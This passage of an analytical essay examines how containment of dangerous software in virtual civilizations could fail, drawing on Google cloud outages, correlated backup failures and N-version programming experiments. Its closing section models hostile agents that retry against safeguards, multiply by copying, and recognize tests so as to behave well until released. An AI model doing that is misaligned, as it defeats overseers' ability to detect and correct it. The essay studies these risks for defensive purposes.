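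The code could not handle missing data. Google had also released it without a feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on a feature gradually, starting with the company's own projects. Google believes a flag would have exposed the bug before it reached customers. The engineers did include a "red button" that could turn off the new checks.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update put a policy with blank fields into the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so Google's systems copied the policy to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the policy, tried to use the missing data and crashed, then crashed again when it restarted. Customers' requests failed because nothing was available to approve them.

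Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They had the red button ready after about 25 minutes and finished applying it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. Google had not programmed them to wait for random, increasingly long intervals before retrying, which would have spread out the load. In the Iowa region, full recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

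The outage disrupted companies including OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare, and its effects lasted about seven hours, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Google's page for reporting outages also went down, so its first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google's cloud, so they lost it at the same time as the services it monitored.

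BTW Media's *One policy, every region* explains that existing computing resources could mostly keep serving users, but customers had trouble inspecting, changing or recovering them. A virtual society in that position would still have its inhabitants, but its operators might not be able to see what a suspicious program was doing or shut it down.

### A meter that read zero

Google's earlier outage, on 14 December 2020, began with a metering error. SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage* quotes the company's explanation. In October, Google had registered the service that identifies its users with a new quota system but had left parts of the old system in place, and those parts reported the service's usage as zero.

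A grace period delayed the consequences. When it ended, automated software reduced the quota of a service that seemed idle. Google had safeguards against unintended quota reductions, but none covered a service with a reported load of zero.

With its quota reduced, the account database could no longer record changes, so its data became outdated. For security reasons, the identity service rejects requests when it detects outdated data. It could therefore no longer confirm who was logged in, and people lost access to Gmail, YouTube and many other services for 47 minutes.

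GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020) includes a timeline of the repair. The quota fell at 11:43 UTC, and by 12:08 Google's engineers had found the cause and a possible fix. They disabled quota enforcement in one data centre at 12:22 and in all of them five minutes later. Error rates were back to normal by 12:33. GitLab, a software company that stored files with Google, could not use Google's support ticket system during the outage because it required a login.

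Neither Google outage involved an attack, and both times engineers got services running again by turning off a limit. Google's preliminary statement on the 2025 outage, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, also attributes the recovery to bypassing the faulty quota check. Turning off a limit is a sensible emergency measure for a cloud company, but on a host built to contain something dangerous, it would remove a protection while the operators were still trying to understand what had gone wrong.

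Suppose the doubling program has reached its quota of 100 copies when operators switch off enforcement. On a large enough host, it would have 1,600 copies after 40 minutes and about 6.5 million after two hours and 40 minutes. Turning enforcement back on would prevent new copies, but somebody would still have to find and remove the extra ones.

### Failing open or failing closed

When a check breaks, a system that fails open lets requests through, and one that fails closed blocks them. In June 2025, Google's Service Control failed closed, though Google had not intended it to. Google promised in its report to redesign Service Control so that each function "is isolated and fails open". It also promised to improve how its software handles errors and to make the software fail open "if need be".

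Failing open makes commercial sense. If the quota check fails open for an hour, a few customers may use more than they have paid for, whereas if it fails closed, every customer may lose service. Failing closed makes more sense for containment, because a single program that escapes its limits might do more damage than an hour without service.

Google makes some systems fail closed. Its identity service rejects requests when its data are outdated because accepting them could let someone into another person's account. In February 2026, a configuration change reduced the capacity of a safety filter that all of Google's Gemini AI models depend on. Customers received errors for almost two hours, according to Google Cloud (2026), so in effect the service failed closed. Operators can thus make a quota check fail open and a security check fail closed. In a virtual civilization, however, the quota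 check would be one of the main security measures.

Failing closed would be much more disruptive for such a civilization than for a company's customers. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, the economist Robin Hanson expects software minds in a competitive economy to do nearly all the work, including maintaining, powering and cooling the computers. If the allocator stopped everyone, it would also stop those who repair it. The host could save its inhabitants' states and resume them later, but the cooling equipment would still need attention in the meantime. Operators could reserve computing power for a small maintenance crew, though the crew's exemption would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to escape the limits.

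A third option is to freeze allocations if the allocator fails, so that every program keeps what it has but none can get more. The doubling program would stay at 100 copies, and everyone else could carry on as before. Google's infrastructure behaved somewhat like this in June 2025, when existing resources mostly kept running. Google Cloud (2021) describes a similar pattern in a networking fault that February, which affected new, modified or moved virtual machines for just over four hours.

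Freezing would not help if a dangerous program already had all the resources it needed. It would also prevent harmless programs from growing when they had to, for example to replace a failed machine. Operators would need a way to shut down programs without relying on the broken allocator. For most failures, though, a freeze would probably do less damage than either of the other options, as long as operators could end it before too many machines failed.

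### Staged rollout and separate regions

In 2025, Google staged the release of its code but not of the data the code used. In its report, Google promised to roll out such data gradually, leaving time to detect problems, even when the business needs the same settings to apply everywhere almost immediately. It also promised to put changes to critical software behind feature flags that are off by default.

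In a gradual rollout, the first region acts as a test for the others. If the policy with blank fields had reached only one region, users elsewhere would have noticed little. But a gradual rollout also delays urgent changes. If operators take an hour to cut a dangerous program's quota in every region, and the program doubles every 10 minutes, it could grow 64-fold in the last region they reach, unless it reaches its old quota first.

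If operators tried to avoid this by applying reductions immediately and increases slowly, a mistaken reduction could reach every region at once and leave a whole virtual society without enough computing power. The 2020 outage began with a mistaken reduction. It would be safer to let operators pause a single account immediately but require them to introduce any rule that affects everyone slowly. However, they then couldn't respond quickly to a threat spread over millions of accounts.

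Keeping regions separate also makes a worldwide quota harder to enforce. A quota of 100 copies works only if each region receives a count of the copies running elsewhere. If 40 regions enforced the limit independently, the program could run 4,000 copies. Operators could divide the quota among the regions, giving each two or three copies, but an honest user who wanted to run all 100 in one place could no longer do so.

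Separate regions or sites also need spare capacity to take over from one another. If three sites share the work equally, the remaining two can replace a failed one only if each normally leaves a third of its capacity unused. A virtual society would have to support fewer inhabitants, or run them more slowly, to keep that reserve.

On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut power to a British data centre that served one of three zones in a Google computing region. The zones are supposed to fail independently. The data centre's backup generators did not start because their controller detected voltage on a supply line that engineers had disconnected for repairs. When the batteries ran out, customers' work moved to the other two zones, which did not have enough spare capacity and became overloaded. Some of the region's control systems also depended on components in the zone that had lost power. The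 main disruption lasted six hours and eight minutes.

Even imperfect separation can still limit the damage. Google Cloud (2026) reports an outage that August, centred on its Oregon region, which disrupted computing, storage and access control for two hours and 22 minutes. Most of the problems seem to have stayed in that region, whereas the June 2025 outage left customers with no unaffected region to move to.

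### If computing power is easy to steal

So far the limits have failed by accident, but for some technologies the most important question may be whether thieves can get around them. A brain emulation would be a software model of a particular person's brain, based on a scan and detailed enough to think as that person does. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue that the risk is closely connected to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can generally enforce their property rights in processing time, but it is more likely to destabilize world politics if that time is easy to steal.

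An emulation could work, and it would mainly need computing power to live. If computers were secure, the population of emulations could grow only as fast as people built or bought machines to run them, and others could see that growth and respond. But a government or criminal group could break into insecure computers and acquire a large workforce in a day, at very little cost. An emulation that wanted more copies of itself could do the same.

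Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. In their view, publishing the technology seems to make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They tentatively favour open research because they see some reasons to think the computers can be secured.

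Current cost estimates support their point about slow processors. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that a single emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips, costing $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. To run one, a thief would have to steal about $0.5 million to $1.9 million of computing a day, and somebody would probably notice. But if the computing requirement fell by a factor of 10,000, an emulation would need only one to four chips, and a thief could hide it in a university laboratory. The post puts the earliest expert forecasts for human brain emulation in the mid-2040s, and prices may have changed by then.

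Security would also have to hold nearly all the time. If an allocator stopped enforcing its limits for an hour, anyone ready to take advantage could make copies that would still exist after the limits were restored. The operators could freely delete surplus copies of an ordinary program, but deleting emulations with experiences of their own might be killing them.

### The power of the operator

Property rights in computing cycles would protect the inhabitants of a virtual world from thieves, but not from the host's operator, who would have no need to steal. Anyone who controls the allocator can cut off an inhabitant's computing power, which stops that inhabitant from thinking. Someone with full control of the host can also read its memory, make copies, and replace the world's current state with a backup.

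This weakens Anokhin's promise of freedom without total surveillance. Nobody would have to monitor the inhabitants' everyday lives, but the means to do so would always exist, and the allocator would already be recording how much each one computed and communicated. People on Earth today have some privacy because watching everyone is expensive, but inhabitants of a virtual world would have it only as long as the operator chose not to watch them or was unable to.

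In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that whoever sets up a virtual environment could program it to return to an earlier state if certain things changed, such as who was in power or which religion was dominant. The inhabitants need not age or die, so this arrangement could last as long as the computers did. Someone outside could still break or reprogram the computers, but the computers might be light years away from anyone who wanted to. Karnofsky finds this disturbing, but points out that the same mechanism could permanently protect human rights or prevent anyone from becoming a dictator.

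Hanson thinks competition would make this kind of tyranny too expensive in most cases. If software minds do useful work, a ruler who resets them to a state from generations ago gets workers who can do only obsolete jobs. Societies that do not pay for resets and spies would outcompete those that do. He agrees that operators could read "the surface" of emulated minds, but doubts this would give them much more control than hearing everything people said, since rebels could speak indirectly and some enforcers would be lazy or corrupt.

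A reader commenting on Hanson's post replies that a ruler could reset people's minds but keep their research results, so a reset would lose less. Hanson makes an exception for a world government with no outside competitors, and for isolated places that are much easier to defend than to attack. This exception matters for containment because, if rival hosts exist, somebody who is refused resources by a strict host can look for a laxer one. A scheme meant to stop every black ball would need all hosts to follow the same strict rules, which is close to the situation in which Hanson also worries about permanent tyranny.

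### Exit and divided control

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, the philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski (2022) examines what operators would owe to emulated minds. He begins with Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, on which one person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something to flourish, can get it only from the second, and the second is free to withhold it. An emulation on a host with a single operator meets all three conditions. Chomanski adds that vulnerability decreases if there are more independent suppliers, if the thing needed is less important, or if the supplier has less discretion.

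Chomanski compares creating an emulation to accepting a genie's offer. The genie offers Balthasar the chance to give a frozen embryo a shot at a decent human life, but will also implant a device that lets Balthasar alter the person's mind or kill them at the press of a button. Accepting would be permissible in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. In the real world, Chomanski thinks, the answer depends on whether institutions give people in Balthasar's position a selfish reason to behave well.

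Chomanski doubts that licensing and inspection would be enough, because the people who do them have selfish interests too. He prefers competition. Emulations that could earn money would pay rival agencies to protect them, and could switch if one treated them badly. They might also be free to choose their citizenship, and governments would then compete for their taxes. He acknowledges that these ideas are only a sketch and would probably not work for emulations of animals, which could not sign contracts.

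Another comment on Hanson's post objects that a landlord treats a good tenant well partly because replacing one is expensive, but an operator could immediately replace a troublesome emulation by copying a more productive one. Emulations might then have very little bargaining power. Competition also works against containment, because emulations that can leave a cruel operator can also leave a strict one. Operators could agree on a few safety rules and compete on everything else, though someone would have to enforce the agreement.

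Anders Sandberg proposes giving emulated people legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, and suggests that encrypted simulation and tamper-resistant hardware might help. Encryption could stop an operator from reading an emulated person's thoughts but still let the operator limit their computing power. It would also prevent safety inspectors from seeing what a dangerous program was doing. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a broader form of this dilemma, in which AI developers must avoid both creating systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

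Several operators could also share control of the allocator. Anokhin proposes a quorum for each robot body but does not say how many parties would have to agree to cut off an inhabitant's computing power or reset the world. Suppose there are five operators, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. If one operator has full control, there is a 10 per cent chance that this operator is corrupt. If any three of the five must agree to a reset, the chance that corrupt operators can force one is about 0.9 per cent.

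Getting three operators to agree takes time, and the doubling program grows 64-fold in an hour if nothing else limits it. Letting any one operator stop a program would be faster, but there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of the five is corrupt and could use that power to silence people. A reasonable compromise would let one operator pause a program briefly, and require three to extend the pause, delete the program or read its memory. These figures hold only if the operators become corrupt independently. If they all answered to one government, or ran the same flawed software, five operators might be little better than one.

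## Backups and correlated failures

Five backups can also be little safer than one if they share software. In *Why Civilization Goes Virtual*, Anokhin mentions "multiple backups and reboots" in passing, as one more reason to think that disasters in a virtual world would be manageable. Backups may be the most attractive part of his scheme, because they could undo a disaster that every other safeguard failed to prevent. How well they would work depends largely on what the copies have in common.

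### The limits of extra copies

If each copy of some data has a probability *p* of failing in a given year, and the copies fail independently, the probability that all *n* fail is *p*^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, three copies reduce the risk from one in 100 to one in a million, and each further copy divides it by 100.

Copies are independent only if the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. Copies in one building share its fire risk, and copies under one account share its password. Reliability engineers have a simple way to describe such correlated failures, called the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each copy's failures comes from causes that hit every copy at once. The probability of losing everything is then about

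β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*.

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers the chance that all the copies fail separately. With *p* = 0.01, *n* = 3 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than a millionth. The total is about one in 1,000, a thousand times the risk for independent copies. Since *n* does not appear in the first term, adding copies cannot bring the risk below β*p*.

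| Copies | Risk if β = 0 | Risk if β = 0.01 | Risk if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If one failure in ten is shared (β = 0.1), two copies protect nearly as well as ten. Making the copies less alike helps far more than adding copies. Two copies with a β of 0.01 are five times safer than ten with a β of 0.1.

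The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) points out in a handbook for analysts that the model ignores causes that affect only part of a group. In its own models of nuclear plants, the NRC counts failures of two components separately from failures of three. Suppose that a copy still shares 10 per cent of its failures, but shares 7 of those 10 percentage points with only one other copy. Under the NRC's formula, the risk of losing all three copies is then about one in 3,200. According to the handbook, the simpler model is still useful when little is known about common causes, as is the case for whatever might destroy every backup of a civilization.

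### Independent programs with the same mistakes

Copying a program also copies its bugs, so a spare that runs the same code will probably fail on the same input. In 1978 computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming. Separate teams write their own programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority's answer. The idea comes from hardware, where duplicate parts tend to wear out at different times. A NASA-led team pointed out in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* that design mistakes need not follow this pattern.

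*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of a missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they had already checked very thoroughly.

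Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 tests in a million. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Three or more programs failed together on 704 tests, when less than one such test would be expected from independent failures. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

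Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but can give a wrong answer when a computer rounds its results. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. Studying in different places did not prevent such overlaps. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times. The programmer with the most experience in this kind of software, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several mistakes with others.

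Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the mistakes. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programs in their experiment had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available, and that the critics had never tested for independence. The NASA-led team tested for independence using 20 programs from four universities, with one of the critics taking part, and the failures were again correlated.

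Critics also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever most of the programs were wrong, even if they gave different wrong answers. The critics said that the system would produce a wrong result only if the errors were similar. This objection has more force when the programs are guarding something dangerous. An aircraft may need a correct answer to keep flying, but a gate that controls dangerous actions could refuse them whenever its programs disagreed. Swedish railways used a pair of programs this way and turned the signals red if the results differed. A gate like this would still let a dangerous action through if every program wrongly approved it.

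Even with correlated failures, a majority vote among three of the students' programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced it to about 0.000001.

AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI systems from several companies had written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, and using a different language or AI system often did not prevent it. Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but most of this gain came from outvoting one bad program that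 accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 programs failed about 173 times on average.

For the most dangerous uses, no realistic amount of testing can show that programs are independent enough. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion uses, testers would need to observe about three billion uses without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that subjective arguments for it are not strong enough either.

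### Restoring from a snapshot

A backup is useful only if somebody can restore a working system from it. Operators usually work from snapshots, which record a system's state at one moment, and they need one from before the damage began. If a program corrupts data on Monday, Monday night's snapshot will contain the corruption. Mirroring, which immediately sends every change to a second site, does not protect against this, because a mistaken deletion reaches both sites within seconds.

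The snapshot must also be free of whatever caused the damage. If it contained even one copy of a self-replicating program, the outbreak would begin again after the restart.

Storage is limited, so operators usually delete old snapshots after a fixed time, and someone has to notice any damage before the last clean snapshot is deleted. Suppose damage takes ten days to discover on average, and undiscovered damage has the same chance of being discovered each day. If operators keep snapshots for 30 days, the chance that no clean one remains when the damage is discovered is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. Keeping them for 90 days reduces the chance to about one in 8,000. This need not triple the storage space, because operators could keep daily snapshots for the first month and weekly ones after that.

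Restoring an older backup also discards more. A company that restores a month-old snapshot has to recreate a month of orders and payments. In a virtual society, the inhabitants would lose a month of memories, and anyone created during that month would disappear.

Restoration also requires a working host. If a flaw in the host caused the disaster, the restored system will still have that flaw. Restarting everything at once can overload even a sound host. In June 2025, Google's recovering software overloaded a database this way.

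The people in charge need a procedure that they have practised. Otherwise they may discover during an emergency that the only copy of the instructions, or of the key that unlocks the backups, was on the system they lost. Practice exposes such problems, but proving that a procedure is reliable takes a long time. A team that tested a full restoration every week would need nearly 58 years without a failure to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 fails.

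Restoring from a surviving backup works only if the snapshot is clean, it has not expired, the host works and the procedure succeeds. If each condition has a 95 per cent chance of being met and the four are independent, restoration will work about 81 per cent of the time.

### UniSuper and the Daejeon fire

In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted much of the computing system of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google staff had left a setting blank when they created UniSuper's private cloud a year earlier, which gave the cloud a one-year term. When the term ended, Google's software deleted the cloud without warning the fund. UniSuper had duplicates in two locations, but it lost both because they belonged to the same subscription.

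The fund had also kept backups with another provider, which helped it rebuild, but its members could not use their online accounts for about a week. Google later said that backups in a separate Google storage service had helped too, because the deletion had not affected them. Keeping copies with a second provider was therefore one way to protect them from the mistake, but not the only way.

On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. It shut down about 700 systems, and full recovery took weeks. The centre had copied data from many of its systems to another site, but it had no outside copy of G-Drive, so about 125,000 officials lost all 858 terabytes of working documents they kept there.

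Officials said G-Drive was too large and too slow to back up elsewhere. At a typical cloud price of around $20 per terabyte a month, a second copy would have cost about $17,000 a month. The government might reasonably have been unwilling to put confidential files on an ordinary commercial service, but it could have built its own storage at another site.

The value of β depends on the threat. Distance between copies reduces it for fires and earthquakes, so a second building would have saved G-Drive. Protection from a mistaken deletion requires copies that different people control through different accounts, so UniSuper's two locations did not save it. Its outside backups were separated by both distance and control.

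### Encryption that everyone shares

Backups in different countries, with different providers, may still rely on the same mathematics. Operators encrypt backups so that thieves cannot read them. They also check that nobody has altered a backup by using digital signatures, which show that the holder of a secret key approved a file. Most of this encryption and signing worldwide uses a few algorithms.

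Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses have always existed in the underlying mathematics, so more careful programming would not have removed them.

The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer encryption standards from NIST, the US standards agency. These standards are meant to withstand quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to such encryption, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

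The public cannot tell how many systems the weaknesses affect, because the companies have named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the statement leaves unclear whether the weaknesses affect the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures. The article also describes an apparent disagreement within the US government. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

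A weakness in a shared cryptographic algorithm could undermine every backup that depends on it. If attackers could break the encryption, they would need to steal only one copy to read the data, so each additional copy would give them another opportunity. If they could forge signatures, operators might be unable to tell a clean snapshot from an altered one. Changing the algorithm would protect future backups, but not encrypted copies that attackers had already stolen.

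The finding also shows why β is hard to estimate. The weaknesses had existed for as long as people had used the algorithms, but an engineer who looked only at past failures might have seen no sign of them.

Moving everything to one new algorithm would create another common cause of failure. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that the company's researchers had found with the help of AI. It significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. No production systems were affected, but the attack shows that new mathematics can have flaws too. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, measures readiness by how easily an organization can switch algorithms rather than by its confidence in any one of them. Organizations first have to know which algorithms they use and where.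 EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026) reports that the NSA has advised the operators of national security systems to inventory theirs.

An organization could also encrypt its most important backups twice, with algorithms based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break both. If each algorithm had a one in 100 chance of being broken, and the chances were independent, the risk of both being broken would be one in 10,000. As with N-version programming, though, nobody could be sure that the chances were independent.

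### Refuges for people and digital minds

A refuge is a kind of backup for civilization. It would protect a group of people underground, under water or in space so they could rebuild after a catastrophe. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Beckstead examined how much refuges would help, and Saad summarizes three limits that Beckstead identified. Some catastrophes would kill the people in the refuges as well. Others would damage the environment for so long that the survivors would have nowhere to return to. Many would leave enough people alive elsewhere that refuges would make no difference. Beckstead also noted that submarines, existing bunkers and isolated communities already provide some of the same protection.

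Saad thinks refuges with digital minds could avoid some of these problems. Digital minds would need no food or breathable air, and no pathogen could infect them. They could emerge and rebuild on a planet where humans could no longer live. Their refuges might also be smaller, cheaper, more durable and easier to hide than refuges for people, so a civilization could afford more of them. Alternatively, people could live in cramped underground quarters but spend most of their time in a spacious virtual world.

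Saad lists longevity among the likely advantages, but today's computers would need replacing long before a damaged planet had recovered. People can raise children without a semiconductor industry, whereas digital minds would need either a very large stock of spare parts or the ability to make new chips. Nobody has built a chip factory small enough to fit in a refuge.

The inhabitants might also be unconscious. Saad says a thriving civilization of unconscious machines would arguably be as bad as extinction. He suggests that digital minds could instead rebuild a civilization in which biological beings, presumably humans, have an important place. That would require that some humans also survive or that the digital minds can create new ones.

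Refuges would all fail together in a catastrophe that could reach every site. The table gives rough judgements for well-built refuges.

| Catastrophe | People underground | Digital minds underground | Digital minds far from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | survive if sealed in time | survive | survive |
| Nuclear war | probably survive | probably survive | survive |
| Self-replicating machines that consume the Earth | destroyed | destroyed | probably survive |
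| Experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter | destroyed | destroyed | probably survive |
| Fatal flaw in software that all digital refuges use | survive | destroyed | destroyed |
| Experiment that destroys the known universe | destroyed | destroyed | destroyed |

Distance protects refuges from most of these catastrophes, but not from faults in the software they share. If the refuges all installed the same updates, one bad update could disable an underground site and a site on the Moon on the same day. A refuge for people would survive that, so a mixture of the two kinds would be safer than either alone.

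Suppose each refuge has a 50 per cent chance of failing to rebuild civilization after some catastrophe. If ten refuges failed independently, the chance that all of them failed would be about 0.1 per cent. If a fifth of each refuge's failures had a cause that affected all ten, that chance would be about 10 per cent. Building another ten to the same design would hardly reduce it.

### A restored society and the same urn

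Suppose a virtual society draws a black ball, the technology destroys the society, and the surviving host restores everyone from a snapshot. The restored society can still draw the same black ball, because restoring it does not change which technologies are possible. Anokhin's argument that small chances accumulate until someone causes a disaster applies to the restored society as much as it did to the original, although he does not extend it to this case.

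The danger returns immediately if the snapshot includes knowledge of the technology. If each of eight billion inhabitants has a one in ten billion chance per year of triggering a disaster, the next one would come after 15 months on average.

The operators could instead delete the knowledge or choose a snapshot from before the discovery. But the restored scientists would have the same training, instruments and unanswered questions that led to the discovery, so they would probably make it again, this time without knowing what it had done. Deleting a whole field of science would delay them longer, but the society would also lose everything useful in that field.

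If rediscovery took ten years, the society would suffer a disaster roughly every 11 years. If each restoration has a 1 per cent chance of failing, there is an even chance that the society will be permanently lost within about 780 years. If only one restoration in 1,000 fails, this rises to about 7,800 years. That failure rate is about the lowest that any number of copies can achieve with a β of 0.1 and a *p* of 0.01. Both periods are far longer than 11 years, but the inhabitants would repeat the same decade after each restoration.

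A physical refuge would have longer to prepare because it would start with few people. Suppose that 1,000 survivors all know how to use the black ball, each has the same one in ten billion chance of doing so each year, and their population grows by 2 per cent a year. The chance of another disaster would reach 50 per cent after nearly 600 years, when the population would be about 140 million. But the refuge's library poses the same dilemma as the snapshot. The more science it preserves, the faster the survivors can rebuild, and the sooner they can build the technology that destroyed their ancestors.

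Backups would give a civilization another attempt, but people can learn from the first one only if they remember what went wrong. If a black ball caused the failure, that knowledge may also let them build another.

The host's operators could keep the knowledge for the society outside the virtual world, watch for research heading towards the black ball and quietly stop it. Only a small group would then have the knowledge, though any member might leak it. The operators would also have to monitor what the inhabitants were studying, which is the kind of surveillance Anokhin wants to avoid. A warning that omitted the recipe would be less intrusive, but curious inhabitants could learn from it where to look.

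A restored society might not repeat its history, however. Its inventors might find a defence before they found the black ball, or its governments might tighten control over dangerous materials in time. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of permanently escaping the danger on each attempt, and each restoration has a 1 per cent chance of failing. Its chance of eventually escaping is then about 96 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without backups. Even if the chance were only 1 per cent per attempt, backups would raise the overall chance to about 50 per cent.

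These figures assume that each attempt is different. A computer that restarts from the same state and receives the same inputs can repeat exactly the same steps, in which case the society would be destroyed every time. Random variation would prevent exact repetition, and the operators could improve the odds by changing something each time, such as how much the society spent on defensive research. But to know which change would help, at least some operators would have to understand what had destroyed the society before.

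## Agents that try to defeat the containment

Operators who understood how an accident destroyed a simulated society might be able to prevent a repeat, but an inhabitant who destroyed it on purpose may look for another way after the restart. Most of the failure rates that engineers and biologists have recorded come from accidents, so they can make a safeguard look far stronger than it would be against an adversarial agent, which looks for the safeguard's weakest point.

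### Accidents and adversaries

Suppose a barrier has 10,000 points where something might get through, and one of them has a gap. An accident that strikes a random point has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through. An agent that could try every point without consequences would be certain to find the gap, after about 5,000 attempts on average, and an agent with the barrier's plans would need only one attempt.

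Google's outage of June 2025 shows the same difference. The faulty code did no harm for two weeks, because nobody happened to enter a policy with blank fields. Someone who knew about the flaw and had permission to change policies could have caused the outage on the first day.

Multiple layers of containment also protect less against an adversary than they seem to. Two laboratory air filters in a row let almost nothing through, partly because a virus, unlike an intelligent agent, cannot wait for a day when both are damaged.

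Retrying makes the problem worse because small chances accumulate over attempts, as they do over people and years. A safeguard that lets through one attempt in 8,000 might protect eight billion people if they very rarely attack it, but an agent that can try 8,000 times without penalty would have a 63 per cent chance of getting past it.

The operators can reduce this risk by noticing failed attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the operators detect each failure with probability *d* and then permanently remove the agent responsible. The chance that the agent ever succeeds is

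*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

If each attempt has a one in 8,000 chance of success (*s*), an agent eventually succeeds one time in 800 when the operators detect 10 per cent of failures, and one time in 81 when they detect 1 per cent. If they detect none, it is certain to succeed eventually. A containment system therefore needs strong barriers, good alarms and people who act on those alarms. OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop the agent that got online in September 2026.

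### Copying and the number of hostile agents

Removing an agent permanently is harder if it has copies. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly themselves. This group changes slowly among humans because people take years to grow up, but among digital minds it could change as fast as someone could obtain computing power.

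In a virtual society of a billion inhabitants, 1,000 would be hostile if the rate were one in a million. If one of them gained control of 1 per cent of the society's computing power, it could fill that share with about 10 million copies of itself. This would take just under four hours if its numbers doubled every ten minutes.

The resource allocator is supposed to prevent such growth. But hostile agents could also multiply within the rules by seeming useful, since employers may pay for thousands of copies of an agent that is good at its job.

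Copying could also make a society safer, because operators could study a few agents closely and populate the society with copies of the ones they trusted. No government can choose its human population this way. If operators chose well, a virtual society might have a much smaller apocalyptic residual than any human society of the same size.

When a society runs many copies of one agent, a mistake in choosing that agent would be in every copy. If a million different agents each have an independent one in a million chance of being hostile, the society should expect about one hostile agent. A million copies of one agent have the same expected number, but almost all the risk comes from a one in a million chance that they are all hostile. That outcome could defeat a safeguard that can deal with one hostile agent.

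Punishment may also deter an agent less than it would a human attacker. An agent that expects its copies to continue its work might not care much about being deleted, though this depends on whether it values its own survival or only what the copies could achieve.

### Agents that recognize a test

The case for populating a society with trusted agents depends on operators knowing which agents to trust. Operators could test an agent before releasing or copying it, but a hostile agent that recognized the test might behave well until the operators let it out.

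More tests would help if the agent sometimes failed to recognize them. Suppose a hostile agent has a 90 per cent chance of recognizing each test, independent of the others, and misbehaves whenever it fails to recognize one. It would have only about a 1 per cent chance of passing 44 tests. But an agent that misbehaved only when it was certain that nobody was testing it could pass any number of tests.

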